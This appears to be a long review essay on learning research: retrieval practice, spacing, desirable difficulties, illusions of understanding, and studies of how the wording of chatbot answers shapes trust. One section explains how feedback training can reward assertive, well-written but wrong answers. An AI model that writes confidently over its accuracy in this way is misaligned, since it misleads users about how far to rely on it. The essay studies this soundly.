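Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared rereading with recall in two experiments. In the first, 120 students read two passages of about 260 words each, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. They then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. On average, they wrote down about 70 per cent of the ideas in the passage they were recalling. In the second experiment, 180 students each learned one passage over four periods, spending each period either reading or recalling it.

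| Share of the passage recalled on the final test | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: read, reread | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| First experiment: read, recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Second experiment: four reading periods | 83% | – | 40% |
| Second experiment: three reading periods, one recall | 78% | – | 56% |
| Second experiment: one reading period, three recalls | 71% | – | 61% |

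Students who reread did better after five minutes and worse after two days or a week. Less reading can't explain why they did worse later, because in the second experiment students with four reading periods read the passage about 14 times, while those with one read it three or four times. The students who read the most also expected to remember the most.

Time may explain part of the second result, because each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period only five. But the first experiment gave both activities the same time, and students who practised recall still remembered 14 percentage points more after a week. A single recall test also seems to provide most of the benefit. Replacing the last reading period with one test raised recall after a week from 40 to 56 per cent. Students who took three tests did only five points better, a difference that could be due to chance.

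Many other studies have found this advantage, which psychologists call the testing effect. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* cites three meta-analyses in which testing led to better long-term retention than restudying. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* puts the average advantage at 0.50 to 0.63 standard deviations.

### Spacing, interleaving and generation

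Spacing means leaving time between study sessions on the same material. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork) calls its benefit one of the most general and robust effects in the history of memory research.

In a 1978 experiment by Larry Jacoby, participants studied word pairs such as "foot/shoe", then saw "foot/s**e" and had to complete the second word. Doing this straight after seeing the original pair did nothing for their memory on a later test, but doing it after many other pairs helped a great deal. They produced the same word in both cases, but they had to work it out again only when there was a gap. By the same reasoning, a student who closes a chatbot's reply and immediately repeats it probably gains less than one who tries to recall it the next day.

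Interleaving means mixing different kinds of problem or skill instead of practising one kind at a time (blocking). In a 2007 study by Rohrer and Taylor, participants learned formulas for the volumes of several solids, such as a truncated cone. A week later, those who had practised the solids in a mixed order solved 63 per cent of new problems, compared with 20 per cent for those who had practised one solid at a time. When every problem on a page involves the same solid, students don't practise choosing a formula, which they have to do in a test.

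The effect also appears in physical skills. Elizabeth Bjork's *Research on Learning as a Foundation for Curricular Reform and Pedagogy* describes a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned to knock down small paddles in three different sequences. Those who practised the sequences in a mixed order took about twice as long to reach their best speed as those who practised one sequence at a time. Ten days later, when the test mixed the sequences, the first group had forgotten almost nothing, while the second performed as if they had never trained. When the test presented one sequence at a time, the two groups did about equally well, so the second group had learned something but could use it only under the conditions in which they had practised.

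Mixing examples of different categories, or interleaving, can also help people learn by letting them compare the categories. Kornell and Bjork found that participants were better at recognising an artist's style in new paintings if they had studied different artists' works mixed together rather than grouped by artist. Seeing one artist's paintings together may make their similarities easier to notice, but telling twelve artists apart also requires noticing how they differ. *Meta-analysis of interleaved learning* found a moderate benefit overall, but interleaving doesn't help with everything, and its effect depended on the material and the setting.

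Generation means producing an answer oneself instead of reading it. In a 1988 study by Hirshman and Bjork, participants remembered pairs such as "salt:pepper" better when they had filled in the missing letters of "salt:p_pp_r" than when they had read both words in full. Readers can use "salt" to work out the other word, which connects the two. Bjork and Bjork argue that people lose a powerful opportunity to learn when they look up an answer they could have produced themselves. This doesn't apply to answers they couldn't have produced, such as the word "mitochondria" for someone who has never heard it.

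### What makes a difficulty desirable

Bjork and Bjork call a difficulty desirable when it triggers processing that supports learning, understanding or memory, and when the learner knows enough to respond to it successfully. How hard something feels is a poor way to tell whether it will help, because a hard task can fail either condition. A page of algebra fails the second for someone who has never seen an equation. A badly photocopied page may fail the first, since a reader can work hard to make out the letters without thinking any more about what the text means.

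Whether a task prompts useful processing also depends on how people already read the material. Mark McDaniel, Gilles Einstein and colleagues had people put the scrambled sentences of a text in order. This helped them remember expository text but not a fairy tale, probably because readers of a fairy tale already follow how one event leads to the next. Filling in missing letters helped with the fairy tale but not the expository text. It made readers attend to individual words, which they may otherwise skim when a story is familiar.

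### Hard-to-read fonts

If difficulty itself improved learning, teachers could help students remember more by using a font that is harder to read. *Fortune favors the bold (and the italicized)* (Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan, 2011) reported that this worked. In one experiment, 28 adults had 90 seconds to memorise facts about three invented alien species, such as what each one ate. About 15 minutes later, those who had read the facts in small grey print in a harder-to-read font answered 86.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 72.8 per cent for those who had read them in large black Arial.

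The researchers then changed the fonts on worksheets and slides for 222 pupils at a high school in Ohio. After units lasting from a week and a half to nearly a month, pupils with the harder fonts scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on their ordinary class tests. This is a large effect for such a simple change, but the evidence is weaker than 222 pupils would normally provide, because the researchers assigned fonts to whole classes and differences between the classes could have affected the result. The gap was about one and a half standard deviations in regular physics, far larger than in any other course, and there was no advantage in chemistry.

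Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, suspected that the unusual fonts had simply attracted attention. In one test, they gave people several lists of alien facts, with one list in a different font. That list was in the easy font for some readers and the hard font for others. Across three experiments, neither a harder font nor one that stood out improved memory.

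Meta-analyses also give little reason to recommend hard fonts. *Does Harder-to-Read mean Better-to-Learn?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) estimated that making material harder to see or hear lowered learning by 0.36 standard deviations. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) found average effects close to zero on both recall and transfer to new problems. Other researchers rechecked the 2018 analysis and found its transfer result fairly robust, but they also found errors in the recall data, so the recall estimate is less certain.

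Hard fonts can sometimes help. Weissgerber and Reinhard found no difference immediately after learning but a clear advantage for the harder font two weeks later, as one would expect from a desirable difficulty. But the theory needs to explain why hard fonts usually don't help.

The typeface Sans Forgetica slants backwards and has gaps in its letters, and its creators claimed that it improves memory. Hall, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Reading Information in “Sans Forgetica” Does Not Help People to Learn*, ran four experiments in which people found it harder to read than Arial but remembered no more. Geller, Davis and Peterson, in *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning*, compared it with generation, in which people fill in missing letters. Generation helped people remember more words, but reading complete words in Sans Forgetica did not.

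This comparison supports the Bjorks' account, because both tasks slow the reader down but only completing the word improves memory. People completing "p_pp_r" draw on what the word means and how it relates to "salt", whereas people reading "pepper" in an odd typeface only have to recognise its letters.

The results still vary between studies. Geller and Peterson, in *Is This Going to Be on the Test?*, found that the effect of the font Sans Forgetica depends on whether readers expect a test. In an earlier experiment with a different font, Eitel and Kühl found that telling people to expect a test improved their scores, while the font made no difference. Readers who have a reason to think about a text can apparently do so whether or not the font is easy to read.

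### When learners need more help

Solving problems without help is a more serious difficulty than reading an awkward font, and for beginners it often gets in the way of learning. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, explains why. People can hold only a few new elements in working memory at once. Some of the load on working memory comes from the material itself, and is greater when a learner has to consider many unfamiliar parts together. Some comes from how a teacher presents the material or what the learner has to do with it. If a task uses up working memory on things that don't help her learn, she has less left for understanding the material.

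A pupil who has to make *a* the subject of the equation (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d*, but knows no method, has to compare the equation with her goal, think of possible moves, and remember which ones she has tried. She may eventually find the answer without noticing why her steps worked. A worked example shows her how to multiply both sides by *c* to get *a* + *b* = *dc*, then subtract *b* to get *a* = *dc* − *b*. She can then concentrate on the pattern of undoing the division before the addition.

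In 1985, Sweller and Cooper compared two ways of practising algebra. Some pupils solved all the practice problems themselves, while others alternated between studying a worked solution and solving a similar problem. The pupils with worked solutions finished practice faster, and afterwards solved problems of the same type faster and with fewer errors. They had no clear advantage on problems of a different type.

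Worked examples lose their advantage over practice problems as learners improve, and they can be worse for people who already know the method. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. A beginner has little to recall or build on, but once she understands the method, reading a full solution spares her work that could help her learn. This pattern is consistent with the testing effect, since the students in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments read each passage before trying to recall it. A sensible sequence would be to study an example, solve a similar problem, and solve another without help some days later.

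Prior knowledge matters for reading too. In 1996, Danielle McNamara and colleagues gave pupils one of four versions of a text about heart disease, which differed in coherence, or how fully they spelled out the connections between ideas. The more coherent versions had clearer links between sentences, or headings and topic sentences that related each part to the whole. Pupils who knew little about the subject understood more from a coherent text, but those who knew more did better with the least coherent version on tests of deeper understanding, such as questions that required inferences or problem solving. This advantage did not extend to recalling what the text said.

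McNamara and colleagues argue that gaps in the text made the knowledgeable pupils work out connections for themselves. For example, a text might say, "The slider contains a wedge. Pulling it down separates the teeth." A reader who understands zippers can infer that the wedge pushes the teeth apart, but one who doesn't may see two unrelated facts and need the text to add "because the wedge pushes between them."

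The coherence study shows that clear wording can sometimes hinder learning. Its incoherent text, unlike a badly printed one, left out connections that readers could supply by thinking about the subject. A chatbot that explains every step to someone who already knows the subject may therefore remove thinking that would help her learn, even if she reads every word. The same explanation could help a beginner, but putting it in a worse font probably wouldn't help either reader.

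### What this predicts about AI answers

The Bjorks' theory predicts that an AI answer will harm learning when it replaces recall, generation or comparison that the learner could have managed. The theory gives no general reason to expect clear writing in an AI answer to reduce learning.

A student who reads a clear account of how zippers work and explains it from memory two days later still benefits from recalling it. If she asks a chatbot again whenever she forgets, each answer makes the explanation easy to recall again without her having to search her memory. In mathematics, she could read a worked solution and then try the next problem herself. If the chatbot solves the whole problem set, she doesn't practise choosing a method, which is what mixed practice is meant to teach. A chatbot's summary of several sources also spares her the work of comparing them.

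AI's effect on a student's learning also depends on what she would otherwise have done. A student who would have reread her notes four times may lose little by asking a chatbot, and could learn more if she has it quiz her. One who would have worked out the answer herself could lose more. These predictions come mostly from experiments with word pairs, short passages and practice problems, so they need testing with students who use AI for real work.

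## Why do people mistake ease for understanding?

A student who thinks she understands zippers has no reason to test herself on them, so her judgment of her own learning affects whether she does the work that would make it last. Psychologists studied these judgments long before chatbots existed, using word lists, lectures and physics classes. People often felt they had learned more when the material was easy, whether or not they had.

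### Judging memory from cues

*Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) sorts the cues people use to judge their learning into three kinds. The first is features of the material, such as whether the two words in a pair are related. The second is how people studied, such as how many times they saw each pair. The third is what they notice in their own minds, such as how smoothly a page reads or how quickly an answer comes to them. People can reason explicitly from the material or how they studied ("I saw it twice, so I should remember it"), but they tend to respond to ease without reasoning about it.

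These inferences are right when the cues are related to later memory, as they often are. In many experiments, people predict moderately well which word pairs they will recall. But they give some cues too much weight and others too little. In a 1997 study by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan, participants practised related word pairs until they had recalled each one twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled each one eight times. Because of the extra practice, they later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but they had predicted that they would remember the related pairs better. Similarly, in Koriat's experiments, repeating a list or showing the words for longer raised recall more than it raised people's predictions of recall.

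When people judge how well they understand something, they seem to notice how easy the material is but give too little weight to how they studied it. A student may therefore rate her understanding of how a zipper works about the same whether she read a clear explanation or recalled it from memory.

### Large type and the feeling of ease

The best-known demonstration that people use misleading cues involves print size. Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, showed 20 students a list of nouns for five seconds each, half in 18-point and half in 48-point type. After each word, the students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recalling it later. They gave the large words an average of 61 and the small words 49, but recalled both equally well.

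The mistake was hard to remove. In another experiment, students took a test and then studied a second list. The test lowered their average prediction from 47 to 32, but they still expected to remember large words better. Rhodes and Castel then told 54 students that size does not affect memory, which shrank the difference to about four points. Only 17 of these students said afterwards that size had influenced them, yet the others had also given large words higher ratings.

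Rhodes and Castel thought that students found words in large type easier to read and took this ease as a sign that they would remember the words. To test this, they made some words harder to read by alternating capitals and small letters, as in "PiAnO". Type size no longer affected students' predictions about remembering those words.

However, people could make the same prediction without feeling any ease if they believe that large print is more memorable. Mueller and colleagues tested this in 2014, and Undorf, Zimdahl and Bernstein (2017) summarise the findings in *Perceptual fluency contributes to effects of stimulus size on judgments of learning*. People recognised and studied 48-point words no faster than 18-point words. Most believed that large words are easier to remember. Size also affected predictions about as much when people made them before seeing the word, knowing only whether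 it would be large or small.

Undorf and colleagues accept that beliefs explain the original result, since both sizes are comfortable to read at a normal distance, but they doubt that beliefs explain everything. In their experiments, pictures or words began too small to recognise and gradually grew, and participants pressed a key as soon as they could identify each one. The sooner they identified it, the more confident they were that they would remember it. In the last experiment, some participants performed this task while others could rely only on their beliefs about size, and the link between speed and confidence appeared only in the first group.

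*Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory* (Chang and Brainerd, 2022) combined 93 experiments on people's predictions of what they would remember and 103 on what they did remember. Larger type raised predictions by 0.38 standard deviations and memory by only 0.05. Some of the results favour the belief account. Type above about 160 points is harder to read than medium type, yet people predicted they would remember it much better. The effect also disappeared when experimenters told participants that large words are harder to read or remember. It was absent in the few experiments where each person saw only one size, and weak or absent for word pairs and sentences.

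Print size is therefore weaker evidence about the feeling of ease than its fame suggests, and it probably matters little when someone reads several paragraphs about zippers. The dispute still matters in practice. A student who expects to learn a lot from chatbots because she believes they explain things well may overrate her learning before she has read a word, and someone could correct her by pointing this out. If she overrates it because the text feels easy as she reads, she may be harder to persuade.

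### Smooth and halting lectures

A lecture is more like a polished AI answer than a word list is, because a lecturer explains something and can do so well or badly. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, by Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, describes an experiment that Shana Carpenter published with three other co-authors in 2013. Students watched one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same woman explained a scientific concept from the same script. In one video she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly.

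Students rated the smooth lecturer 4.2 out of 5 on average and the halting one 1.5. The two groups remembered about the same amount, but the smooth delivery made students overconfident. Those who watched the smooth video expected to recall about twice as much as they did, while those who watched the halting one predicted their recall fairly accurately.

But the video was very short and showed only the lecturer. In their 2016 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues used a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, which is about how people tell a real signal from noise. Students heard the lecturer but never saw her, and only her voice differed between versions. The students predicted their scores on a 20-question multiple-choice test, which they took right away, after ten minutes or after a day.

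| When students took the test | Smooth: predicted | Smooth: actual | Halting: predicted | Halting: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 62% | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| After 10 minutes | 44% | 56% | 48% | 62% |
| After a day | 63% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

Predictions did not differ reliably between the two versions in any of the three experiments. The only reliable difference in scores came after a day, when students who had heard the smooth lecture did better.

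Carpenter and colleagues suspected that students had judged their learning by something other than the lecturer, so in the last experiment they asked students what they had relied on. More than half said they had relied heavily on the difficulty of the material or on their own ability to learn. Only 27 per cent of those who heard the smooth lecture said they had relied heavily on the lecturer. These 12 students were clearly overconfident, while the 21 who relied heavily on the lecturer in the halting lecture were not. The groups are small, and students can be wrong about the reasons for their judgments, as the print-size experiments showed. But the result suggests that a smooth explanation misleads people mainly when they treat its smoothness as evidence of how much they have learned.

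Other experiments have found the original pattern with longer lectures. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used a 31-minute video in which the lecturer either moved about and gestured or read from his notes in a monotone. Students who saw the livelier version thought they had learned more, but scored no higher when tested immediately or a day later. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) also found that a smooth lecture raised students' estimates of their learning but not their scores. Telling students beforehand that the lecturer was experienced or inexperienced affected neither their estimates nor their scores.

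Students sometimes learn more from the better speaker. In *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) set out to replicate the 2013 study in three experiments. They also showed students a second video to see whether taking one test made their next predictions more accurate. The smooth lecturer generally raised students' predictions for both videos, but also improved their recall.

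*Gender Bias Interacts With Instructor Disfluency* (LaPaglia, Miller and Protexter, 2022) tested 72 students on a six-minute talk about cocoa. Those who heard a fluent speaker answered an average of 7.4 of 10 questions correctly, compared with 6.5 for those whose speaker said "um", rushed some sentences and skipped back and forth between slides. The two groups' predictions of how they would do hardly differed. LaPaglia and colleagues suggest that a speaker who stumbles disrupts the message, while one who only slouches does not. That seems plausible, but Carpenter and colleagues also varied only the voice and found no drop in scores on an immediate test.

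None of these experiments found that smooth delivery reliably lowered scores. It often made students more confident, and it sometimes helped them learn. This fits the expectation that easy wording affects judgment more than it harms memory. Spoken delivery is only loosely comparable to AI answers, though, because a halting speaker can lose an audience in ways that plain but clumsy writing would not, and a reader can reread a sentence.

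Experienced teachers can mistake a confident manner for content, as a well-known hoax from 1973 showed. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor who knew nothing about mathematical game theory to lecture medical educators on it as "Dr. Myron L. Fox". They had him fill the hour with vague references, irrelevant jokes and contradictions. More than 90 per cent of the audience found the talk interesting and well organised, and nobody reported suspecting a hoax. The researchers had no comparison group and did not test what the audience thought they could explain.

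### Learning more and feeling that one has learned less

In the lecture experiments, students watched and listened in both conditions. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, instead varied how much of the work students did themselves. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two class meetings, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. Each group had one lecture and one active class, and each of the two instructors taught both ways.

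Both kinds of class used the same handouts, slides and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping. The instructor then gave the same full solution as in the lecture. The difference is much like asking a chatbot for a solution right away versus trying the problem before asking.

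At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then answered 12 multiple-choice questions written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. After the active class, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The pattern was similar for both topics.

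Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active classes more disjointed than the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students took these feelings as signs of poor learning. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and after accounting for that rating, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. The researchers treat the rating as a measure of how smooth the teaching seemed, because other students said in interviews that they understood it to mean clarity, organisation and flow. But students may rate an instructor as effective because they feel they have learned a lot, so the rating doesn't show which came first.

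Students also took the test right after class, so it measured performance more than lasting learning. Deslauriers and colleagues did not test whether the active class's advantage grew or shrank over the following weeks.

### Effort as a bad sign

If students take effort as a sign that they aren't learning, they may give up the methods that help them most. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf, 2019) calls this the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis. For example, a student who tries to recall how a zipper works finds it tiring to search her memory. She infers that recalling isn't teaching her much, and next time she rereads the explanation.

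She might also reread because she can't face the effort of recalling, even though she knows it works better. Or she may do it out of habit or because a teacher once told her to. The remedy depends on the reason. Telling her that recall works should help if she has misread what her effort means, but not if she already knows it works and dislikes the effort.

Kirk-Johnson and colleagues had participants try two ways of studying, rate how much effort each took and how well it taught them, and then choose one for future use. In one study, the choice was between practising different kinds of material mixed together and practising one kind at a time. In two others, it was between recalling material and restudying it. In all three, participants who found a method more effortful rated it less effective, and those who rated it less effective were less likely to choose it. In the third study, participants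 who chose the more effortful method remembered more in the long run. A fourth study suggested that the pattern did not arise because participants were asked for ratings.

These results support the hypothesis, but they rest largely on correlations between ratings made by the same person. Someone who disliked a method might have rated it low on both scales. Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014), in *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, address this more directly by changing how people interpreted their effort. They led learners to attribute extra time spent on an item either to its difficulty or to their own choice to invest more in it. Spending longer on an item lowered learners' judgments of how well they had learned it when they attributed the time to difficulty, but raised those judgments when they attributed it to choice.

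Deslauriers and colleagues tried giving students such an explanation. At the start of another physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes presenting the evidence for active learning and explaining that students' feeling of learning can mislead them. By the end of the semester, over 65 per cent of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75 per cent said the talk had helped. Some might have changed their minds during the course even without the talk, and a better opinion of active learning doesn't necessarily mean that they studied differently.

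### Finding out by trying to explain

Judgments of learning usually concern whether someone will remember a word or pass a test. Understanding how something works is harder to judge, and people overrate it even when they haven't just read an easy text. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named this illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, devised a way to measure it. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes the procedure:

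1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7 by reading what a poor, a middling and a thorough explanation of a crossbow would look like. They then rate how well they understand each device on a list.
2. They write a step-by-step account of how one of the devices works.
3. They immediately rate their understanding of that device again, then go on to explain and re-rate others.

The second rating is usually lower. A participant who first rated her understanding of a zipper at 5 might find that she can name the teeth and the slider but can't explain what makes the teeth lock, and lower her rating to 3. Researchers use the size of this drop to measure the illusion. Later researchers have found similar drops for political policies, economic issues and mental disorders.

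Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop in ratings for facts, stories and procedures, so general overconfidence can't easily explain the result. People can check whether they know a capital city by trying to name it, but they have no such quick check for a mechanism, and someone who can picture the parts may not notice that she doesn't know how they interact. Regression to the mean, a statistical artefact that some critics suspect, makes unusually high first ratings fall back towards the average when people rate again, but it doesn't explain why ratings fell so much more for mechanisms than for other kinds of knowledge.

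Explaining one thing can also make people more modest about how well they understand other things. In Wilson's first experiment, participants' ratings of their own understanding fell even further for devices they had not explained than for those they had. In her second, part of the drop lasted a week, including for devices that were new to them.

Explaining a chatbot's answer right after reading it is a weak test of understanding. A reader may do well only because the words are still fresh, and she will stay confident that she understands. Explaining it from memory a few days later gives her better evidence of what she has learned.

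### Searching the internet

One popular account of the illusion is that people don't clearly separate what they know from what others know. Almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can say why. In 2016 Sloman and Rabb told participants about invented phenomena. People said they understood these better when they read that scientists could explain them and that the explanation was easily available, even though they had learned nothing about how the phenomena worked.

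In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil tested whether the internet has the same effect. Some participants searched online for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without going online. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics. The searchers gave themselves higher ratings.

People can overrate their understanding because of how they got an answer, as well as because it reads easily. Eliseev and Marsh found that searching had this effect even when the comparison group read the same explanations, so easier wording can't account for it.

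## What happens when only the wording of an AI answer changes?

Few experiments on AI answers change only the wording. Researchers who lengthen an AI answer or add an explanation usually give readers more information too, so either the wording or the information could explain a change in trust.

### Why chatbots write smoothly even when they are wrong

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it to write grammatical, natural sentences on almost any subject, including subjects on which it gets the facts wrong. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback:

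1. People read several answers to the same question and rate them or pick the best.
2. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that the second model gives its answers higher scores.

Suppose a rater who knows little about zippers compares a correct but hesitant explanation with a confident one that gets the slider wrong. She can't check the mechanism, but she can see which answer is better written. If she prefers the confident one, she rewards its error along with its style. Raters who know the subject favour the correct one, so training also rewards accuracy, but only as far as raters can recognise it.

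For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity and had people rate them. In their overall ratings, people took many kinds of error into account but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies. They preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of which answers contained errors. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that training models on such ratings makes them more assertive.

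Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Before rating the responses, the 1,396 participants scored how much various qualities mattered to them, and factuality averaged 89 out of 100. But among responses to the same prompt, ratings were at least as strongly related to length, formatting and refusal language as to the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities participants had said they wanted.

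A computer can count words exactly but can only roughly estimate how factual a response is, which makes length look more important by comparison. Longer responses may also contain more useful information. The results therefore don't mean that people care more about length than truth. They support the idea that ratings reward style, but they don't show how strongly this affects current chatbots, because the ratings date from late 2023 and Chen and colleagues studied what people rewarded, not what models learned from it.

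### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust an AI's answer more when its explanation is longer. In one experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers had the models write long explanations, short ones, or only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The researchers also varied whether the model expressed low, medium or high confidence.

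People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50 per cent for someone guessing. The average was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with no explanation, and the data gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

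Expressions of doubt also had a strong effect. People were least confident when the AI said it was "not sure", more confident when it said "somewhat sure", and most confident when it said "sure". This comes closer to changing only the wording, although an honest "I am not sure" is also useful information. The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the content too. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Its unsure version added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

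A model's internal probabilities can provide a better basis for expressing doubt. They separated right from wrong answers in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 59 to 60 per cent for people who read ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an AI whose wording was confident only when its internal probability was high, by keeping the ratings from cases where the wording and the probability matched. People's confidence then followed the AI's accuracy more closely. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

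The study shows that people can become more confident without becoming better judges, but it doesn't show that length alone caused this. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, and people may have responded to those reasons even though they couldn't evaluate them. A stricter test would compare a concise explanation with a wordier one that makes the same points.

### Adding explanations or sources

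In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them replies from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last column applies the same rates of agreement to an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, a case the researchers did not test.

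| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident in their final answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. On average, people rated Theta's justification 5.5 out of 7 for both right and wrong answers. Participants often found the wrong answers more plausible because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

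The last column shows why explanations can still be useful. If an AI is usually right, people do better when they agree with it more often, even if they don't get better at finding its errors. An explanation's effect on overreliance therefore matters most when the AI makes many errors, or when a single error could do serious harm.

Unlike explanations, sources made people both more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, although most participants never opened a link. The links led to real, relevant pages, so the result may not apply to an AI that cites poor or invented sources.

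People also noticed some problems in well-written explanations. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this, and 83 per cent when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

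### Which kinds of explanation create false trust?

An explanation can give reasons to accept an answer, describe how the model reached it, or give reasons to doubt it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these types of explanation on difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

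Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated while working on the problem), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
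|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. Their figures only partly support this. A one-sided argument made people slightly more likely to accept wrong answers, but increased their acceptance of right answers more. The full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60 to 75 per cent and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone.

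The case for showing both sides is somewhat stronger, because people who saw both accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each version had only 25 participants, who made about 200 judgments in total, and the main results include no tests of statistical significance. Differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The effect of an explanation may also depend on what the reader knows. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve it, or couldn't solve it. Those who said they knew the answer judged correctly 80 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer alone, compared with 62 per cent when they saw arguments for and against it. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem were right 47 per cent of the time with the answer alone, 57 per cent with arguments for and against it, and 59 per cent with the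 full reasoning trace. Perhaps people who know a subject can judge an answer directly, while others need clues from the explanation. These subgroups are small, though, and participants may have misjudged their own knowledge.

### Persuasive wording at a similar length

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came closer to changing wording alone. They had GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. The model then explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three kinds of explanation had similar lengths and reading levels, but the most persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

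The 320 participants saw information about each person, such as how many hours a student spent studying, along with the AI's prediction. A quarter saw no explanation, and the rest saw explanations in one of the three styles. The researchers expected persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often, decide less accurately and become less well calibrated.

Explanation style had no significant effect on accuracy, and there was no evidence that it substantially changed calibration. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Reliance didn't keep rising as the explanations became more persuasive, and it tended to fall with the most extreme ones. People also took longer to decide when they saw the most extreme explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language made them suspicious.

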